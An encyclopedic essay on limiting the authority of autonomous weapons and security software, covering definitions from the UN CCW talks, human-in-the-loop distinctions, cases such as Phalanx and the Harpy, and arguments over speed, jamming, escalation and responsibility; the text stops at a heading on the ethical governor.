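# Bounded Autonomy: Limits on What Machines May Decide in Weapons and Security Systems

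## What it means to limit a machine's authority

Bounded autonomy gives a machine authority to act without asking a person first, but only for specified actions and under specified conditions. Armed forces rely on it, usually under other names, for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Companies and governments rely on it for security software that responds to a cyberattack before anyone has read the alarm. In both fields, people value the machine's speed but worry that it will take a wrong action that nobody can reverse or answer for. The opposite arrangement, unrestricted autonomy, would let a machine choose and carry out its actions without such limits and with no person able to intervene.

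Weapons with some autonomy predate the debate about them and go back at least to the 1970s, when engineers developed automatic guns for warships. Governments have discussed rules for such weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty on arms that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. A group of government experts working under the treaty adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The report includes an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon. The review conference ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Repeated disagreements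 over what "autonomous" means have slowed the talks.

### Autonomy, function by function

The word "autonomous" describes a single function better than a whole machine. An attack involves several functions: finding an object, identifying it, selecting it as a target, attacking it, and assessing the damage. A system is autonomous in one of these functions if it can perform it without human input at that moment. A drone may fly itself to a valley and follow a truck along a road while a soldier decides whether to fire. The drone is then autonomous in navigation and tracking but not in target selection. A network of sensors may find and identify vehicles by itself but have no means of attacking them.

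Which tasks a machine performs autonomously matters as much as how much autonomy it has. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) compare a machine that tracks a target after a person has identified it with a machine that finds a target and then hands the tracking to a person. They consider the first much less troubling. The second is more troubling because the person who takes over the target also takes over the machine's identification of it.

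For weapons, most governments and campaign groups focus on selecting and attacking targets, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls the "critical functions". An autonomous weapon system is usually defined as one that, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, and the automatic ship guns of the 1970s meet it without any. Better recognition software would help those guns distinguish between targets, but it would not make them more autonomous.

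### Schraagen's comparison with bounded rationality

*Bounded Autonomy*, a 2024 book chapter by the human-factors researcher Jan Maarten Schraagen, derives the term by analogy with Herbert Simon's work. Simon argued that human minds are too limited for the problems they face, so people build a simplified model of their situation, reason sensibly within it, and settle for an option that is good enough. They are rational, but only relative to that model. Schraagen argues that machines are likewise autonomous only relative to a simplified model of the world, and are far from autonomous in the world itself.

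Schraagen defines full autonomy using three conditions from the engineer David Kaber. The machine must be able to keep working in its environment (viability), perform without help (independence), and set its own goals and strategy (self-governance). A ship's automatic gun is viable and independent in the setting its designers had in mind, but it sets no goals, so Kaber would call it merely automated. Schraagen prefers to relax the conditions. A boundedly autonomous machine keeps a limited set of functions going for a limited time, depends on parameters that people fixed beforehand, and pursues goals that people chose.

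This leads to a division of labour between machines and humans. "Platform autonomy" is the machine's capacity to select and engage targets after activation. Schraagen uses "mission autonomy" to mean deciding what the machine should do and within which constraints. Despite the name, humans make these decisions, and hundreds of people often take part, from designers and testers to the staff who spend months choosing targets.

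The analogy conflates two kinds of limit. Simon's bound is a limit on ability that nobody chose and no order can lift. A rule that a drone must stay within a certain valley is a decision about authority, and it can be tighter or looser than the drone's competence. Problems arise when the rule is looser, because the drone then has permission to act in conditions it cannot handle. In what follows, "bounded" refers to authority.

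Schraagen also has to answer the philosopher Linda Eggert, who objects that control before activation does not show that control after activation is unnecessary. Schraagen accepts the logic but holds that if a weapon's choices surprise the people who programmed it, the testing was inadequate and commanders should not use the weapon. This reply relies heavily on testing, yet elsewhere in the same chapter Schraagen warns that test conditions often fail to represent those of use, and that surprise never goes away. Eggert's objection therefore still holds, at least for settings that the testers did not foresee.

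### What a limit has to settle

Limiting a machine's authority requires deciding which action it may take, against what, where, when, and on what evidence, and who can stop it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft from the CCW talks, covers most of these. It calls on states to restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself. It also calls for a means of timely deactivation or self-destruction, and for assurance that the weapon cannot significantly alter its mission parameters without human intervention. These measures do not specify the evidence on which a weapon may fire, which the draft addresses indirectly through testing and training.

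Evidence should be considered separately because it determines how tight the other limits must be. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, describes a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car, but not reliably from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from farmland and building sites, or use it only at night, when farmers are at home and enemy tanks are still deployed. The time limit then compensates for the weapon's weakness in recognition, provided the farmers are in fact at home.

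People can limit a machine's authority in several ways. Some limits are physical. A drone with one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and a drone with a range of five miles cannot reach a city fifty miles away, whatever its software does. Other limits are orders, settings that an operator enters before launch, or software checks such as the "ethical governor", which blocks any lethal force that does not meet its coded rules.

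The law of armed conflict sets the outer limit on what a machine may be authorized to do. Much of that law is in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, and the law's duties apply to states and people, not to machines.

*Distinction* requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians as such. It also rules out weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military objective. A related rule protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, so a uniform alone does not make someone a lawful target.

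*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Harm and advantage have no common unit, and either can change quickly. Destroying a radar may be worth a great deal on the morning of an air raid and very little by the evening.

*Precautions* are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians: doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means that reduce the harm, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The duty to call off an attack is hard to meet with a weapon that no one can recall.

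*Rules of engagement* are the orders an armed force gives its members on when, where and against whom they may use force. Commanders often make these rules stricter than the law requires, for political or tactical reasons, and may change them at short notice, in which case a machine's settings have to change too.

### Two scales

Military writers usually describe human involvement by a person's position relative to a "loop" of decision and action. A human *in* the loop must approve each action. A human *on* the loop watches the machine act by itself and can stop it. A human *out of* the loop (Wood writes "off") can neither approve nor stop the machine's actions once it has started.

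Terms such as "human in the loop" describe what a person can do while the machine is running. They don't specify how much the machine may do, although people often treat them as a scale from safe to dangerous, with bounded autonomy at one end and unrestricted autonomy at the other. A planning program might be able to propose a strike on any object on a map but need an officer's approval before anything happens. It has a human in the loop, yet its range of possible actions is almost unlimited. A weapon that can attack only one kind of radar, in one area, for one hour, may have no human supervision and still have very little room for action.

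Wood defends unsupervised weapons using Sean Welsh's distinction between a "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and a "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood argues that control comes from the policy loop, because a person who fixes the place, time and target type narrows the possible outcomes so far that the weapon becomes an extension of that person's will. Whether this amounts to "meaningful human control", the standard that many campaigners demand, is disputed.

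A weapon without a supervisor can still have limits, but preset limits and human supervision are not interchangeable because they fail in different ways. Preset limits reflect only what the planners knew in advance. If a column of refugees enters the area after launch, a supervisor may notice, but the target settings will not change. However, a supervisor who has two seconds to react may add almost no protection beyond what a well-chosen limit provides.

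The boundary between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is also less firm than the terms suggest. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry, describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within its area. The entry classes the gun as out of the loop even though a commander can switch it off, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself and a human reacts far too slowly to keep up. On this view the difference is one of degree, and it depends on how much time a human has to intervene as well as on whether there is a switch.

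### Four cases

A device can be tightly limited in one respect and hardly limited in others. A landmine with a pressure fuse, for example, explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. It stays where soldiers buried it, but unless it has a mechanism to disarm or destroy itself, it can remain live long after the war. It responds only to weight, so a loaded bus may set off an anti-tank mine as readily as a tank would. People can stop it only by finding and removing it.

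Wood cites anti-tank mines as proof that humans need not exercise control over a weapon at the moment it takes effect, and calls their use acceptable when soldiers take proper precautions. Yet Wood also holds that responsible use of autonomous systems requires narrow limits on both area and time, and a mine with no expiry is limited in area but not in time.

The American Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper are guns that serve as a ship's last defense against incoming missiles. Operators switch the system on and set minimum and maximum values for target characteristics such as speed and angle of approach. The gun then searches the air around the ship and detects, tracks and fires at whatever falls within those limits. Its targets are objects, not people. The guns fire on so little evidence that, as Schraagen notes, they also destroy friendly targets that match the profile.

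Schraagen describes crews who supervise the Phalanx gun in real time and can physically disable it, which puts a human on the loop. *Warfare* classes Phalanx with the sentry gun as out of the loop because no crew can match its speed. Both are partly right, since the crew can end a malfunction that lasts for minutes but probably cannot prevent the first wrong shot.

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a built-in warhead. It flies a search pattern over an area until it detects a radar that meets its criteria, then dives into it and explodes. Schraagen counts the Harpy, and possibly Ukraine's Saker Scout drone, among the very few operational weapons with a human out of the loop. The Saker Scout reportedly recognises 64 types of military object.

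Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who wrote an early guide to the subject, argue that weapons such as the Harpy differ from ordinary guided missiles because the person launching them chooses a class of targets rather than a particular target. Schraagen finds the difference superficial because people program the target parameters in both cases. But the difference affects how the person launching the weapon can judge civilian harm. Someone who fires a missile at a known radar can check what is near it and weigh the likely harm, while someone who launches a Harpy must make that judgement for every place in the search area where a radar might be. Schraagen writes that the Harpy would still comply with distinction and proportionality. This is plausible for distinction, since radars of the chosen type are normally military, but proportionality depends on the radar's surroundings, and a radar signal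 carries no information about them.

**Software that isolates an infected computer.** A security program detects a pattern that suggests an intrusion and cuts the affected machine off from the network to stop the attack from spreading, which security staff call containment. The program may take only this one action, only on the owner's network, and an administrator can usually reverse it within minutes. The program does not attack an enemy, so the law of targeting has little bearing. The same six matters still need to be settled, and the hard one is "against what". Isolating an office laptop disrupts somebody's work for an afternoon, but isolating the server that runs a hospital's drug records could injure patients, even if the detection was correct. Time is short here too, and Wood argues that many defensive cyber tools must act without human oversight to work at all.

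### How the definition changes what a rule covers

Lundgren and Wood sort existing definitions into two families. Under the "standard" view, which the United States, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch broadly share, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself after activation. The American wording counts such a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it. The "demanding" view requires more than this. In a 2017 defence document, Britain reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that it possessed no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Because the definition was so demanding, this assurance committed Britain to little. Britain has since softened the wording.

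The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard offered a fuller and more demanding definition in 2022. They define an autonomous weapon as one that changes its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, may also change the rules by which it does so, and exerts physical force. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could test a self-rewriting machine well enough for it to pass the legal review that the 1977 Protocol requires of new weapons. The definition would therefore make every autonomous weapon illegal, deciding in advance whether any could be lawful. Schraagen similarly objects that commanders would never accept such a weapon and that the definition excludes nearly everything in service.

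Both criticisms depend on a strict reading. Taddeo and Blanchard say that a system "may" be able to change its rules, which makes that ability optional. At minimum, the system must change its internal states, and a gun that updates its estimate of a missile's path arguably does so. Whether a system meets the definition can therefore depend on who interprets it, which is a drawback in a definition meant for law.

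The table applies four definitions to the four cases.

| Definition | Pressure-fused mine | Phalanx | Harpy | Isolation software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States wording | Yes, read literally | Yes | Yes | No, not a weapon |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025: can "identify, select, and engage" | Doubtful: a pressure fuse identifies nothing | Yes | Yes | No, not a weapon |
| Taddeo and Blanchard, on the strict reading | No | No | No | No |
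| Lundgren and Wood, base definition of an "autonomous system" | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lundgren and Wood think the standard view is too broad to be useful beyond basic principles. Read literally, it covers landmines and missile interceptors. It could also cover trained dogs, and perhaps even a chatbot that chooses foreign internet users and sends them propaganda, since the chatbot "selects" and "engages" them. And because it refers to what a weapon *can* do, a strict reader might say that a broken weapon falls outside the rules. They propose a base definition that is limited to machines and includes the phrase "if properly functioning". Drafters would then add whatever a given rule needs: the autonomous functions, the level of autonomy, whether the targets are people or objects, whether the system moves, and whether it operates in cyberspace.

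This is a sensible way to write a rule for one kind of system. It helps less with a treaty, because the parties must still agree on which additions to adopt, and they already disagree about that. A broad definition is also less of a problem than Lundgren and Wood suggest, because a regulator can start with one and then exempt particular systems. The American directive exempts mines and cyber capabilities in this way, and the experts' draft of December 2025 leaves room to exclude certain types of system later.

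The ICRC instead wants to keep the broad description and add specific prohibitions. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. The ban would cover a sentry gun that fires at people but not Phalanx, although both perform the same functions autonomously.

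Small changes in wording can change which weapons a rule covers. The December 2025 draft stated that a weapon is not excluded merely because someone can use it without killing. The experts' 2026 report, as quoted by Lundgren and Wood, refers to a system capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood consider even this too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground, and would ask whether the designers intended the weapon to be lethal. A test of capability would cover both Phalanx and the Harpy, but under a test of design, the maker of a drone that hunts unmanned radars could argue that it is not a lethal weapon.

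## Arguments for and against leaving the decision to the machine

Armed forces have mostly practical reasons for wanting machines that choose their own targets. An attack may arrive faster than a person can react, or an enemy may cut the radio link to the person who would decide. Some engineers also argue on moral grounds that a machine without fear or anger could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Opponents point to the risks of error and escalation, the difficulty of assigning blame, and what attackers owe the people they kill. Better technology could address some of these objections, but others would apply even to a machine that never mistook a target.

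### Speed

The philosopher Robert Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons, but his *Killer Robots* (2007) contains one of the clearest statements of the argument from speed. Sparrow observes that faster and better-guided missiles keep shortening the time between noticing an attack and being hit. In some kinds of fighting, especially in the air, that time will become too short for a person to make a decision, so a force that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't.

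Missile defence does leave people very little time to decide. A missile that appears 15 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 50 seconds, and the crew needs part of that time to work out what the radar is showing. A commander planning to attack a command post or a group of soldiers has more control over the timing, and can often wait a few minutes for someone to check the target. The consequences of a mistake also differ, because a missile has nobody aboard. The need for speed therefore justifies automatic defence against incoming weapons, within limits on area and target type, but gives little support to automatic attacks on people.

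Ukrainian developers want interceptor drones that find and hit Russian long-range attack drones such as the Shahed, which carries no crew. Azhnyuk, a developer, argues in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that a computer can detect the target sooner than a human and manoeuvre better. He forecasts that thousands of such systems could be in place by the end of 2026, but Ukraine's deputy defence minister told the BBC that no complete system existed yet, although some devices had part of the capability.

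Others expect the pressure to spread well beyond air defence. In AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026), a senior Ukrainian official expects AI systems to join into networks that speed up decisions across the battlefield. If one side's network halves the time from sighting to strike, the other side has less time to respond and more reason to automate. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that once one country could field weapons that need no oversight, every other country would have a strong incentive to follow.

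The argument about speed can also support keeping the decision with people. If human decisions are too slow only because the enemy has automated, an agreement to keep people involved would remove much of the need for speed on both sides. A serious obstacle is that each side would have to trust that the other had not changed its software. An incoming missile would still leave a ship's crew short of time, whatever the two governments had agreed about target selection.

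### Jammed links

A remotely piloted weapon depends on a link to its operator, and an enemy can jam the signal or destroy the equipment that carries it. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, adds that large drones send so much data by satellite that bandwidth limits how many can fly at once, and that the satellites would be among the first targets in a major war. A submarine must avoid transmitting before and during combat, or the enemy will find it. Advocates of autonomy conclude that a weapon must be able to act alone or it will fail when it is most needed.

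The war in Ukraine has tested this argument on a large scale. In September, Thomas (2026) reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at about 95%. Jamming therefore threatens most of an army's striking power. Yet one of the main responses has been the fibre-optic drone, which unspools a thin cable behind it and gives an enemy no radio signal to jam. According to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard was using in September 2026, up from about 20%.

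These figures weaken the claim that a drone must act alone or fail, since a pilot connected to the drone by cable can watch the target until impact. But they come from one force, and they show which drones it flies without measuring how often they hit. A cable also cannot guide a drone to a refinery a thousand kilometres away.

Software offers another way round jamming. In "terminal guidance", a program steers the drone over the last stretch of its flight, usually towards an object the operator has already picked. LB.ua's October article *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("Development can no longer be stopped", 2026) describes growing use of this technique and warns that jamming may lose its effect. УНН's September article *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported that AI was helping drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct course under jamming, but could not yet fully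 replace the operator.

A drone that loses contact can continue towards the target its operator chose, fly home, or crash somewhere harmless, so it does not have to select a target itself. Jamming is a good reason to automate navigation and tracking. It is a reason to automate target selection only when no person could have picked the target before contact was lost and the mission is too important to abandon. Hunting submarines in the open ocean may meet both conditions, and there are few civilians there to hit by mistake.

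Accounts conflict on whether either side in Ukraine has gone further. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration and finds human oversight still critical in decisions to attack. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reaches a similar conclusion from more than a dozen interviews, though it counts only weapons that navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, September 2026) still describes both armies' drones as semi-autonomous, but predicts battles with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous ones within a few years.

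Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim that Ukrainian forces tested drones near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and that the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight once switched to a "Terminator mode". The journal treats the claim as unconfirmed. More recently, Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December with autonomously guided drones, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Her report does not establish that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. If they did, military usefulness would not make the choice lawful, because a machine's mistakes are most likely to kill civilians in a city.

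Armies have fought for years almost entirely without machines that select targets, but they may have lacked machines that were good enough rather than a need for them. An earlier Euromaidan Press article, *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, noted that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. The demand for such machines will be easier to judge once they work.

### Better conduct than soldiers

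In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that soldiers often break the laws of war and that fear, anger and confusion are among the main causes. Machines need not have any of these. In his view, if they also learn to recognise lawful targets, they will kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, even though they will still make mistakes.

Arkin bases the first premise on a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Fewer than half of the soldiers (47%) and of the marines (38%) agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. Asked whether they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree.

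These numbers are disturbing, but they don't support the conclusion well. They mostly concern attitudes, and conduct that could occur during a search or at a checkpoint. A machine that selects targets would not stop a soldier from kicking a prisoner. The reluctance to report is better evidence for another of Arkin's proposals, that machines working alongside soldiers could record violations, which they could do without using weapons.

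The premise about emotion has more force. A machine has no life to protect, so it can wait for better evidence where a frightened soldier would shoot. It also need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin cites the belief that this contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. However, a drone's remote pilot is not in danger either, so much of the benefit is available while a human still makes the decision. Arkin acknowledges that abuses occur with remotely piloted drones too, and worries that distance numbs the people who kill with them.

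A machine's better sensors could likewise assist people instead of replacing them. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same place. Ramos gave permission to fire, the platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome, but still opposes letting software decide in close ground combat. Arkin could answer that exhausted people may ignore good advice. The episode is evidence that human judgement fails under pressure even with excellent support, but it doesn't show that a machine given the same misleading reports would have judged better.

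Most critics concentrate on whether machines can recognise lawful targets. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, names three deficiencies. Sensors may identify a human being but reveal little else. Programmers have no definition of a civilian to turn into code, because the 1977 Protocol defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. Machines also lack the common sense to interpret what they detect. Sharkey's example is the Harpy, which cannot tell a radar on an anti-aircraft post from one on the roof of a school.

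Sharkey also divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon that causes the least harm, and American forces already had software for it. For example, if a strike near a school would kill 200 children, the software might find a bomb that would kill only 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to strike at all, which depends on the target's value and how the attack will affect the rest of the war.

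Part of this criticism seems out of date. In 2012 Sharkey expected machines to achieve perhaps some limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. If reports about Ukraine's Saker Scout are right, they already have. Cases that depend on context rather than the object's appearance remain harder. Sparrow's examples include a man who carries a rifle as a matter of honour, a disused tank in a playground, and a warship so badly holed that its whole crew is busy keeping it afloat. In 2016 Sparrow thought that judging such cases would take human-level general intelligence, a prediction that better technology could prove wrong.

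In the meantime, a commander can avoid many of the hard cases. Sparrow accepts that machines may reliably tell military from civilian objects when they hunt submarines, fight aircraft, or attack air defences and artillery in a defined area. Even in these missions, recognising surrender or a disabled enemy remains difficult. Arkin also lists recognising combatants among the "daunting problems" that research has yet to solve, and his ethical governor depends on other systems to do this.

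### How much better than human is good enough?

Sparrow argues that even if machines killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, that would not be enough to justify letting them decide. A soldier who wrongly kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse this by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Soldiers owe civilians full compliance with the law even if they seldom achieve it, and in Sparrow's view Arkin's comparison of machines with soldiers works only for someone who cares about nothing but the total number of deaths. Frightened civilians might prefer robots to a brutal army, but that would not justify using robots either, because the civilians would be choosing between two threats that somebody else had imposed on them.

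Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, defend a comparative standard without simply adding up deaths. They borrow an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so that about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million:

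19,000,000 × 1/19,000,000 + 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 + 10 = 11 deaths.

Fewer people die under the unequal policy, but it is objectionable because it puts a million people in greater danger for the benefit of the rest. Using robots would be wrong for the same reason if it protected the attacker's soldiers by shifting danger onto the other country's civilians.

Simpson and Müller think robots can avoid this objection. If a force that includes robots poses a lower risk of unjust death to civilians than an all-human force would, the civilians gain as well, even though the attacker's soldiers gain more. Villagers below a new dam are in a similar position if the dam might collapse but reduces their overall risk of drowning. Simpson and Müller therefore permit such weapons provided that the risk to civilians is lower than it would be from an all-human force and as low as technology can feasibly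 make it.

Simpson and Müller's answer to Sparrow is persuasive up to a point, because insisting on perfection could leave civilians in more danger. But it permits the weapon only where someone has shown that the risk is lower, and they say that whether it will be lower is a deep and difficult question. The comparison of risks also assumes that the war will happen either way. Sparrow fears that governments will go to war more readily when their own soldiers are safe. Civilians could then face less risk in each operation but more risk overall, although remotely piloted drones raise the same worry. These points support using the weapon only for tasks and places where tests show that it endangers civilians less than the human alternative.

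### Failure outside tested conditions

Tests can justify using a weapon only if they resemble the conditions in which it will be used. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe the "brittleness" of systems that learn from data, whose performance can drop sharply when conditions differ from those in training, even in ways a person would consider irrelevant. A program that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert.

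Broader training may not be enough. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a weapon that engineers train on many landscapes but test only in temperate Europe. Adjusting it to do well in those tests may unintentionally make it worse in the tropics. The problem may go unnoticed before a war, since it is hard to see how the software reaches its results.

An enemy will also create unfamiliar conditions deliberately. LB.ua's article discusses decoys meant to fool AI guidance, and earlier tests will not have included the newest ones. One remedy is to keep testing in combat, but this exposes people to the errors that the tests are supposed to find. According to Kryzhanivska, analysts suspect that Russia is using its recent daytime attacks with jet-powered drones to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later use.

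Engineers could reduce this problem with more varied training, or with software that reliably detects situations it cannot handle. Sparrow doubts that such detection is an easy shortcut for moral judgements, because recognising that a decision is ethically difficult takes much the same understanding as making it. All this supports confining a weapon to conditions that resemble its tests and withdrawing it when the enemy changes those conditions, but it does not require a general ban.

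### Escalation between opposing systems

Machines can also start or widen fighting that neither government wants. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of an autonomous system patrolling a tense border. Soldiers on the other side fire warning shots, and the system classifies the shots as an attack and either returns fire or recommends doing so. A person might have recognised the warning, or at least called a superior.

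Better recognition could prevent that mistake, but two machines can also escalate while working as designed. Suppose systems on both sides of the border are programmed to return fire immediately, and a rifle goes off by accident. One system responds correctly to a real shot, the other responds correctly to the reply, and within seconds the two sides are exchanging fire though nobody decided to attack. Better machines would only speed up the exchange and make it more accurate. A slower response would give people time to ask what happened.

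These examples are hypothetical, and the war in Ukraine is only a limited test of them. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) describes fighting there between robots, but the two countries were already at war. The danger is greatest in a crisis, when troops face each other and nobody has yet decided to fight. Limits should therefore be stricter in peacetime. They could, for instance, ban automatic return fire across a border while still allowing a ship to shoot down a missile. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add a slower danger, that rivals unsure what such weapons can do may overinvest in them and look for conflicts to test them in.

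### The responsibility gap

Sparrow's best-known objection applies even when the machine makes no error. An autonomous aircraft that is working properly and has read the scene correctly might bomb a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons, because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a person did this, there would be a war crimes trial. Sparrow asks who should stand trial for the machine's act.

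1. War can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Killing without this treats the enemy "like vermin".
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it learned to act in ways that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chose its own target, because the commander did not control that choice.
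4. The machine is not responsible, because holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and it cannot suffer.

Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is unethical because nobody is left to blame. The alternative is to punish a commander for something the commander could not control. Sparrow compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices and so are outside their commanders' control, but are too young to bear full responsibility.

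The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes Sparrow's premise that machines cannot be punished. Sparrow anticipated this objection, arguing that a machine whose suffering mattered enough to count as punishment would be a moral person, so sending it to war in a human's place would still put a moral person in the fighting.

The premise about commanders is weaker, and Simpson and Müller attack it using Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers. People readily blame Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, for the killings those children carried out. Likewise, someone who lets a learner drive alone is responsible if the learner crashes. Giving a dangerous task to an agent that is not competent to do it is negligence.

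That works for weapons that a commander should have known were unfit, but less well for a weapon that passed demanding tests and then did something nobody foresaw. For such cases Simpson and Müller borrow from engineering the idea of a "tolerance level", the range of conditions that a bridge, for example, has to withstand. If the bridge collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, beyond what anyone could reasonably require it to survive, people may die without anyone being to blame. A military robot could have a tolerance level too, and they allow that it might permissibly attack, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants. They accept that nobody would be to blame for such deaths, but deny that this makes the weapon impermissible, provided it meets their two conditions on risk.

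Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance, as if signing a "blank check". Consent makes later punishment less unfair, but it doesn't give the person any more control over the machine. An official who expects never to face a court may also sign casually.

The responsibility gap therefore supports limiting autonomous weapons more clearly than it supports banning them. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that existing weapons were still comparable to other long-range arms that may go astray, and conceded in 2016 that some planned weapons would have no agency. A commander who sends a predictable weapon into a small area for an hour against one type of target has made most of the relevant choices and can fairly be held responsible for the result. As the machine gains freedom to learn and set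 its own priorities, the commander makes a smaller share of those choices. A more intelligent machine would therefore make the problem worse unless it was also more predictable.

### Delegating the decision to kill

Some advocates of a ban hold that commanders have no right to hand the decision to kill to a machine, however well the machine would make it. In their view, the law of war not only separates targets from non-targets but also requires someone to consider the lives at stake and decide whether taking them is justified. A commander can pass authority to a subordinate because the subordinate takes on the duty that goes with it, which a machine cannot do. If a machine's judgments are better than a person's, they argue, it should be used to advise the person who decides.

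Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that a commander who launches one has made a decision and delegated nothing, as Wood does in the "policy loop" defence of unsupervised weapons. The strength of this argument depends on how much people decided before launch. A commander who sends a weapon to find any armed man in a province has not considered any particular attack or decided who will die.

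This argument does not depend on how accurate the weapons are, so better technology cannot defeat it. It supports a ban on weapons that decide for themselves to attack people, and it would also forbid a Harpy from diving on a crewed radar unless a person had judged that attack. It does not forbid a ship's gun from destroying a missile, because no one is inside the missile. Its weak point is the premise that each lethal attack needs its own human decision. Anyone who accepts that premise must also condemn the anti-tank mines that Wood defends.

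### Respect for the enemy

By 2016 Sparrow's objection rested on respect for the enemy rather than on who could be blamed. He drew on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another must be aimed at that person "as a subject". A soldier who considers whether someone is a lawful target acknowledges that the person might have a right to live. When a machine selects the target, no human has acknowledged this or decided that the person should die.

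Sparrow then raises a serious objection to this reasoning, which treats the machine as the killer. A machine that is not a moral agent may be only a tool, in which case the relationship that matters is between the victim and the officer who launched it. That officer may not know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away. If firing the missile is compatible with respect for the victim, it is hard to see why launching the robot is not.

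Sparrow answers that respect depends partly on shared convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and societies partly determine which acts express contempt. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots authorised to kill, and interprets this hostility as a widespread belief that such killing is degrading. A treaty could then turn that belief into law, as earlier treaties did with revulsion at chemical weapons. Sparrow admits that this basis for a ban is weaker than many critics would like, but considers it sufficient.

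The argument depends heavily on why people in the survey object to killer robots. They may think it degrading to die by machine, or they may expect the machines to malfunction and shoot the wrong person. The second objection could fade as the machines improve. Conventions also change, and people who live for years under drone attack may come to see a machine's choice of target as no worse than a pilot's. An argument that seems independent of technology could therefore lose support as the technology becomes familiar, unless a ban takes effect first and helps preserve the convention.

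## Software that blocks unlawful attacks: the ethical governor

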